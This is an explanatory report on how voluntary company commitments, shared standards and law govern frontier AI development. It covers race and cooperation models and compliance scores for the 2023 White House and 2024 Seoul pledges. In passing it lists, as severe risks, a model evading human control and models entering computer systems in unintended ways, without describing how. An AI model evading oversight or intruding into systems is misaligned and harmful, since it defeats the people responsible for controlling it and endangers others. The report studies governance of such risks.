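# Industry-wide responsible AI practices: how company commitments, shared standards and public policy govern frontier AI development

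## How company promises, shared standards and law are meant to fit together

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They work under voluntary commitments, shared standards, and laws that borrow from both. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. A shared standard is a written specification of good practice that several companies use and that outsiders can check each of them against. A company's responsible-AI programme consists of the teams, policies, reviews and publications it uses to manage the risks of its AI.

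Definitions of frontier AI vary. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that it was too imprecise for a regulator. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) defined the frontier relative to existing models, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Legislators tend to prefer a measurable threshold. A Utah bill of 2026 applied to developers that train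 models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a bill in Congress uses the same number, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Computing power is only an indirect measure of ability, since better data or algorithms can also produce a leading model.

### Why governments turned to the companies

Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, including what data went into a model, what their own tests found and which safeguards failed. The UK government's press release on the Seoul summit commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into frontier risks. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point about regulators, who may regulate the wrong things if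 they do not understand the industry. Several contributors to that paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so even the case for regulating the companies drew on their own staff. The drawback is that the people best placed to say which rules are practical also work for the firms that would have to follow them.

Another reason is that AI changes faster than lawmaking, a gap scholars call the pacing problem. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later DeepMind had built Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on several websites. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator behind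 the Utah bill, objecting to a proposed three-year bar on state AI laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A company can revise its testing procedure without a vote in any parliament, but it can weaken the procedure just as easily.

Policymakers also disagree, most sharply in the United States. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Fiefia's bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House objected. The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects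 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain.

Some officials want company promises for their own sake, not as a substitute for a law they would rather have. Trump has spoken of "tremendous self-policing" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), and his vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

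### The expected sequence

People who saw company promises as a route to regulation had a fairly definite path in mind. Anderljung and colleagues described most of it: developers pilot safety practices, the useful ones grow into national and international standards, and a regulator eventually enforces legal requirements based on those standards.

1. One company tries a practice on its own models and learns what it costs and what it catches.
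2. Rivals adopt the practice, either quietly or through a joint promise.
3. Companies, outside experts and standards bodies write the practice down precisely enough for an outsider to check it.
4. A legislature requires the practice, often leaving the technical detail to the standard.
5. A regulator enforces the requirement, companies change what they do, and the experience shows everyone which parts of the rule need rewriting.

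European product law offers a precedent for linking standards to statutes. Since the 1980s, EU legislators have often set a broad safety aim and left the technical specification to standards bodies. A company that follows one of the resulting European standards, known as harmonised standards, is legally presumed to have met the matching duty. For general-purpose AI, the EU also has a code of practice, drafted with companies and experts, that providers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

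Anderljung and colleagues listed fines, public naming of offenders and the withdrawal of licences as ways to enforce rules, and noted that all of these depend on information. A regulator may therefore need powers to demand documents, inspect sites and order audits. They thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient by itself, but could build the testing methods and auditing organisations that a later law would need.

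Several people at the Seoul summit expected this to happen. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said the companies' commitments would help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected them to speed up shared standards. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The UK government published these forecasts in an announcement meant to present the commitments as a success.

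Testing for dangerous capabilities before release has followed most of this path. Testers try to find out, for instance, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* committed the company to keep piloting governance practices and to invest in ways of assessing dangerous capabilities, partly to inform regulation. That month, OpenAI and six rivals promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for testing models for severe risks and for responding when tests show danger. Many of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt.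 Shared standards have lagged behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks still do not fully align with international risk-management standards, and no standardised external audits exist. Even so, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The path would be complete if a regulator found one company's tests inadequate and the other developers strengthened theirs in response.

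| Date | Event | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Joint promise, at first by seven companies |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Joint promise by 16 companies from several continents |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Optional way to show compliance with a binding law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State law |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Joint promise by six companies |

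The dates fit the expected sequence until the last row, so the five steps describe what many people hoped for in 2023 better than they describe the order of events. In 2023 the signatories intended their promises to stand only until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023). Officials called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Accord came a year after California had legislated, but it is another promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page with no formal enforcement mechanism. Its signatories have since returned to the unfinished work on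 standards. In December 2026 they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*.

General law can also apply to the companies without starting as a company promise or a shared standard. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

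### Fairness and privacy work, and work on severe risks

Companies ran responsible-AI programmes before governments began asking for frontier commitments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, dates his company's work to 2016. The older programmes deal mainly with fairness, privacy and transparency. They cover questions such as whether a lending tool disadvantages one group of applicants or whether a product exposes personal data. Staff can often measure these harms in products already in use by comparing error rates between groups or counting leaks.

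Severe risks are events that could hurt very large numbers of people, such as a biological attack or a model evading human control. Because such events are rare or have never happened, a clean record so far is only weak evidence of safety, and staff have to infer the danger from tests run in advance.

The two kinds of work share many tools, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and system cards, which companies publish with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The White House commitments of July 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), list commitments on both. Companies promised security testing to guard against biological and cyber risks as well as broader effects on society, and public reports on both security and bias.

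Later promises have focused more on severe risks. The Seoul signatories affirmed earlier good practice, including research on societal risks, but the frameworks they promised to publish cover only severe risks. The controls in the Accord cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. A company with a long record of fairness work may therefore have done little about severe risks, and the reverse is equally possible.

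### What would show that a promise worked

Evidence about these programmes comes at four levels, and people who argue about whether the programmes "work" often have different levels in mind:

1. The company published a document.
2. The company carried out a practice.
3. A decision changed.
4. Harm or risk fell.

The Accord is a useful example because its signatories have set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The announcement would be a document, while an auditor's examination of the controls would be evidence of a practice. If the findings led a company to postpone a planned release, the audit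 would have changed a decision. That still wouldn't show whether models then broke into fewer outside systems, which is much harder to establish.

Some of those auditors will probably count as external evaluators, organisations outside a company that test its models or check its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does the same work from inside the company, with access to internal systems and staff. This access matters because a company's public documents can understate or overstate what it does in practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments using only what the companies had disclosed, so the scores are good evidence of disclosure but much weaker evidence of conduct. A zero means that the search found no sufficient public documentation, and a company with sound but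 secret security measures could receive one. They also warned that a company can announce its participation and change nothing.

Even if a company verifiably did what it promised, that does not show that the promise was the cause, because the company might have done the same without promising. Nobody can directly observe this counterfactual. For example, OpenAI promised in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework, but one of its vice presidents, Anna Makanju, pointed out in the same press release that the company had adopted one, its Preparedness Framework, the year before. OpenAI could keep that part of its promise by continuing what it was already doing. The promise may still have mattered, since a company may find it more embarrassing to abandon a practice after pledging it to two governments, but the framework's existence does not show whether it did. Where a company did start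 something new after signing, an approaching law, a worried customer or a recent accident might explain the change equally well.

Comparing signatories with other companies raises a related problem, known as a selection effect. Careful companies are more likely to join, so a programme can appear to produce care that its members already took. Suppose 90% of signatories test their models before release and only 40% of other companies do, a gap of 50 percentage points. If 80% of signatories would have tested anyway, the promise accounts for 10 of those points and selection for the other 40. Observers can't see that 80%, because it describes what signatories would have done if they hadn't signed.

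Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and that companies that signed early tended to do better than those that signed later. Membership may have improved their conduct, but it is at least as plausible that large model developers signed first and joined the forum because they had more staff for safety work and more reason to publish about it. Some of the commitments also suited them better. For example, a promise to protect model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other firms' models. Every company in the study had signed, so the scores allow no comparison with companies that had not. The study recommends, among other things, that each company report six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed what it did.

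Better evidence of whether pledges change companies' behavior is possible but hard to get. Researchers could track signatories and comparable non-signatories before and after a pledge to see whether the gap between them widened. An internal record from the time, in which staff cited a commitment as their reason for a costly choice, would be more direct evidence. If a company stops a practice soon after withdrawing a promise, the promise may have been what kept the practice going, but the company may also have withdrawn the promise because it had already decided to stop.

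## Why a company would keep a costly safety promise

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, but we can work out when keeping a promise would pay. Suppose a frontier developer has promised to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the tests take long enough for a rival to reach the market first. If the company cares only about profit, it will keep the promise when

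d + (1 − a)s ≤ r + qF

This inequality is an illustration made up for the purpose. It comes from no published model, and the numbers below are invented too.

The left side is the cost of the promise. The direct cost of testing, d, covers staff, computing power and outside experts. If no rival took the same precaution, the company would lose business worth s. Because a is the share of rivals that do take it, the actual loss is (1 − a)s. On the right, r is the gain in reputation from keeping the promise, q is the chance that someone discovers a breach, and F is the penalty that follows discovery, such as a fine or a lost contract.

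Let d = 20, s = 100, r = 10, q = 0.1 and F = 200. If only one company tests, it pays 20 + 100 = 120. Keeping the promise gains it 10 in reputation and avoids an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20, for a total benefit of 30. This is less than the 120 it pays, so it breaks the promise.

| Share of rivals that follow (a) | Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty (F) | Cost of keeping | Reputation plus expected penalty | Result |
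|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 200 | 120 | 30 | Company breaks the promise |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 30 | 30 | Break-even |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 110 | 110 | Break-even |
| 0 | 0.5 | 220 | 120 | 120 | Break-even |

Shared standards raise a, because rivals can see exactly what they are agreeing to and customers can ask the same of all of them. Outside checks raise q. Law raises F, and it usually raises a as well because it binds every company. The expected penalty is q times F, so better detection reduces the penalty needed. A company acting alone would need to face a penalty of 1,100 to keep its word at q = 0.1, but only 220 at q = 0.5. Some penalty is needed even if every rival tests, because testing costs 20 and the reputation is worth only 10.

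Whether a company tests depends heavily on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose it has four rivals with the same costs, and q is 0.1. It will test only if it expects all four to test, because a single cheat lowers a to 0.75 and raises the cost to 45. Everyone testing and everyone cheating are both stable outcomes, and a group of identical companies could end up in either.

The inequality overstates the case for cooperation because it includes the business a company loses to rivals that cheat, but not the business it could win by cheating while they comply. If that business were worth 50 when all its rivals are testing, keeping the promise would cost 20 + 50 = 70, against the same 30. Recruiting more rivals would then not help, and someone would have to raise q to 0.3 or increase the penalty.

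### Cooperation between developers

The gain from cheating on a cooperative rival has its own place in the analysis by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They considered two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. If p is the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperating, it does better to cooperate when

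p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (it cooperates alone) > p × (it defects alone) + (1 − p) × (both defect)

where each bracket stands for the company's payoff in that case. They read five ways of encouraging cooperation off this expression. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual cooperation, loses less when the rival lets it down, gains less from cheating, or expects a worse result when everyone cheats.

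Without such help, companies can race to the bottom on safety. A company that cuts its safety work gains on its competitors, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues asked why they don't race to the bottom too. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies bear much more of the cost of unsafe products.

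This analysis is explicitly limited to pessimistic cases, in which being first carries at least a moderate advantage. That advantage may not exist, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. If late entry is profitable enough, s is small and the company loses little by testing. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cooperates early can build trust and avoid retaliation. However, real companies can comply partly, and their rivals may not be able to tell whether they have breached an agreement. A precise written standard would make breaches easier to identify.

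Competition can increase safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing sellers generally invested more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The provider could invest too little, because the sellers kept part of the benefit of its safety work. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, although they also sell their own products.

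### Races in which the companies cannot respond

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing to another team's successful AI. At an enmity of 1, the team minds such a loss as much as a disaster.

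If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins. With n teams and enmity e, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. For two teams at full enmity with μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk in this example, because a better chance of winning no longer justifies any loss of safety.

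Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when every team can see every other team's capability. The formula for two teams with the same values then gives a 67% chance of disaster instead of 50%. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, but one with a rival close behind will cut them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled competitive pressure among three developers that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have. When the developers in the model race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise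 their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

Gan measured the pressure to race by the reduction in total hazard a developer requires before it will accept another month of delay. Developers acting together would require 0.25 percentage points, just enough to compensate them for receiving their profits later. A racing developer requires about 8.3 points: 0.25 as the same compensation for waiting, 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and 7.5 because it is competing for the prize.

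These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The contest has a large effect in the results partly because Gan used it to account for that assumed speed. The comparison between acting alone and acting together depends less on the exact figures. If one developer adopts the slow pace by itself, its rivals slow down only partly, and a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold because each would gain by speeding up again.

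The model also bears on the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Suppose audits led every developer to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But developers would also raise their research spending from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes speed less dangerous to them, and this would offset part of the benefit.

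### Races in which they can

Both of these models assume that companies choose only once, but actual companies watch each other and change course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

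Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on how dangerous racing is to the firms themselves. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome they found. If it is high, holding development back to the threshold is stable and racing is not. If it is intermediate, either outcome can persist, much as everyone testing and everyone cheating could both persist among the four rivals above.

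The boundaries depend on how much a firm's profits grow with its own capability, how much they shrink with its rival's, and how fast safety advances. In one numerical case, the boundaries are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.0, and the actual hazard rate is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to hold back together, but a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up with about 1.5% less than it would get by racing. Because this loss is small, the difficulty seems to lie in knowing what the rival will do.

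Restraint holds in this model because each firm can quickly answer a breach by racing. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between a firm building a more capable model internally and releasing it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival finds out. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. The q in the inequality is therefore incomplete, because it matters when an inspector discovers a breach as well as whether one does.

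This differs from the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the danger, because the two models let firms respond to it in different ways. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival race ahead can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages racing. The kind of information also differs somewhat. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company ran its promised tests without telling competitors how capable its AI system is, which would keep some of the benefit of transparency with less of the harm.

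### Promises backed by a sanction

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study voluntary promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. In their model, players race to finish first and win a large prize. Working safely costs money and is slower than working unsafely, which costs nothing. However, an unsafe player may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won.

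The results fall into three zones according to the probability of disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, players choose unsafe work when that probability is below about 78%. Below about 33%, unsafe work is also best for the group. The dilemma lies between those figures, where the group would do better by working safely, but copying the most successful player leads players to work unsafely.

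Han and colleagues then let two players agree in advance to work safely. Either could decline and take risks openly without punishment. If a player signed and then cheated, an outside institution could slow it down, or its partner could do so by giving up some of its own speed. In the dilemma zone, these agreements made unsafe work less common, and when risk was low, they left players free to go fast. Punishing every unsafe player, whether or not it had signed, suppressed risk-taking even where the group gained from it.

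When punishment was weak, however, some players signed agreements in order to exploit those who signed honestly. The model's honest signers also protected themselves by working unsafely whenever the other side refused to commit, and some company safety frameworks contain a comparable clause about competitors' behavior. A real pledge with no sanction lacks the punishment that mainly produced these results.

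Timing makes a safety promise harder to keep. In a two-company game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces to study how language models play it, a company earns 1.4 more points per round for unsafe work, whatever its rival does. The risk builds up unseen, and whether it leads to harm is decided only at the end, after nine rounds on average, when the company with more progress takes a prize of 100. A manager in that position sees the gains from cutting corners every quarter and may never see the harm.

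### Harm to outsiders

The inequality at the start omits the people whom testing is supposed to protect. Suppose testing costs the company 120 and would spare those people an expected harm of 1,000. Society would benefit from the tests, but a company acting alone still skips them because its calculation leaves out the 1,000. The same company would keep a promise to publish a summary of its safety policy if that cost 5 and lost it no customers, even if the summary prevented almost no harm. An observer who counted kept promises could therefore record a high score even though the risk had barely changed.

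Larger penalties have a limited effect. As Askell and colleagues noted, a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost far more. If a company is worth 500 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, even a penalty that ruined it would bring the right side of the inequality to only 60.

The race models also leave out losses to bystanders. Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as collectively preferable at disaster probabilities of up to about a third, but they count only the racing companies, which lose only their winnings in a disaster. Counting bystanders would make that threshold much lower. Gan notes that the common rule in his model maximises the developers' payoff and ignores losses to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

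Companies do take some of them into account. Askell and colleagues treated firms as pure profit-seekers to examine a bad case, but did not think this was accurate, since staff often care what their products do to people. Safety work can also improve the product, which lowers d or even makes it negative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety for many types of accident, but that frontier companies are neglecting the research needed to investigate and reduce catastrophic risks. That distinction seems reasonable, because a product that leaks its customers' data loses customers, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen mostly harms people who never bought it. The objection is therefore most serious for promises about severe risks, the kind of promises governments have lately been asking for.

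### Promises made to keep a law away

A company may also volunteer precautions to avoid having stricter ones imposed. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon called businesses' sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection strange, "if not downright suspicious". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) had already explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* how such a strategy could succeed. Organising and campaigning for a stricter law is expensive, and if companies volunteer enough, the law's supporters have too little left to gain to justify the expense.

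Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 40. If companies volunteer measures worth 61, the law would add only 39, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 61 instead of the 60 it would have netted by campaigning. But if the campaign would cost 90, measures worth 11 are enough to prevent it. A pre-emptive promise therefore delivers more when the threat of law is more credible. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this motive in data on toxic chemicals. A greater threat of regulation, which they measured by the growth of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

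The threat of law can be added to the original inequality. Suppose untested models cause more of the accidents that lead lawmakers to act, so that skipping the tests raises the chance of a strict law by 10 percentage points, whether or not anyone discovers the breach. If the law would cost the company 300, avoiding that extra risk is worth 0.1 × 300 = 30. This raises the right side to 60, so the company will now keep its promise if 60% of its rivals do, instead of 90%. If the threat fades, the company loses this extra incentive. Avoiding the law also benefits every company in the industry, including those that promised nothing, so each would rather leave the effort to the others.

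Companies may also have faced no serious threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) described voluntary agreements with government as possibly weak tools that officials use when political opposition rules out a tax. Such an agreement shows what a government could get, but is little evidence of what companies feared. The 2026 Accord may be closer to this case than to a bargain struck under threat, because the White House behind it had opposed state legislation.

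Still, a promise that companies make to avoid a law can end up shaping one. Lawmakers who want a rule can start from wording that companies have already accepted and shown they can follow, which makes it harder for those companies to call the rule unworkable. California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it requires plans much like the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul 16 months earlier, though the timing alone doesn't show that the drafters took their text from that promise.

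Companies that keep their safety promises have their own reason to want a law that makes rivals do the same. In the worked example, a company that tests alone bears a cost of 120, which drops to 20 once the law makes every rival test too. Innes and Sam (2008) listed the hope of prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs among the motives for voluntary environmental action. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Askell and colleagues attributed the call to the weak commercial return on safeguards when companies face neither liability nor regulation for misuse. The same motive worries some critics, and Fudenberg and Koh report their fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

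A law based on company promises can also carry over their gaps. If companies have pledged to publish their test results but have not pledged to delay a release, drafters will have existing wording for the rule on publication but will have to write the rule on delay themselves, against the opposition of companies that never agreed to one.

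## Pledges to governments and how far they have been kept

If the reasoning about incentives is right, companies should keep a promise more often when doing so is easy, or when outsiders can spot a breach and penalize the company for it. Frontier developers have made three main pledges to governments that allow a rough test of this: to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Researchers have scored compliance with the first in detail and counted how many companies carried out the central duty of the second. It is too early to judge the third, because its first deadline is 31 December 2026.

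### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies signed essentially the same eight commitments, set out by the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page document included no deadlines and no inspector. Only one of the eight commitments, a promise to report publicly on models, gave outsiders any way to check compliance.

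Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. They used public documents and judged each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
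| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average company met 52% of the indicators in the published version of the study and 53% in an earlier version. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with four (13%). Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as the reporting of flaws, which has two. If each commitment counted equally, the average would be 48%.

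For example, the companies had promised to keep model weights in a suitably secure environment, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues made each of these promises an indicator and scored the companies on the public evidence for it.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
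| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The other 11 | No | No | No | 0% |

The companies received eight yeses out of a possible 48, or 17%. The earlier version of the study also gives 23%, because one of its tables credits Palantir with all three indicators. According to the discussion beside that table, however, no company earned full marks.

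A "no" means only that the team found no public evidence. Companies have a good reason to say little about weight security, since describing their defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, so the others could probably disclose more.

A zero for the reporting of flaws is stronger evidence of a broken promise. Companies had promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses, and to include AI in any bounty programmes they already ran. Eight of the 16 scored zero. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so if a careful search finds none, there probably isn't one. Anyone could see that these companies had not done what they promised (q in the earlier inequality was high), but no penalty followed (F was close to zero).

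The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and generally met the indicators by default. The eight that made them averaged 84%. Removing the other eight companies' 32 points would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.

Some of the other results fit the idea that companies first keep the promises that require little of them. All 16 published what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models, but only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. All 16 earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. The pattern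 has exceptions. For example, no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so is presumably not very expensive.

The scores also depend on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. Since about half of the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the one on "protecting children". They gave Meta the point for this commitment because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with Salesforce, which claimed credit for its bounty programme but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic finished one indicator apart, which is too small a difference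 to rank one above the other.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023. These comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven early signers are the forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September signers. Early signing alone therefore does not seem to explain the high scores, though one company is too little evidence to be sure.

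Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. But companies that were already more committed may have been more likely to join, which could explain the gap equally well. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, scored lowest of the six members. This fits both explanations, since membership could improve conduct over time, or the founders could have been the most committed companies from the start.

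Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done to meet their commitments, and six replied. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method, report that her findings largely matched theirs, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or encouraging outside reports.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul signatories took on a duty that is much easier to check. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The text reproduced by AGORA has eight numbered paragraphs, under which a company will:

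1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
3. explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all of this;
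6. assign people, responsibilities and resources to the work;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out these duties, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit;
8. explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models and its adherence to the framework.

The fourth paragraph contains the most demanding promise in any of the three pledges, because a company that kept it could have to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs, and signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

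Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether the 20 companies published anything. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list anyway. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the position in December 2025 was:

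| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Published something else (2) | IBM, Samsung |

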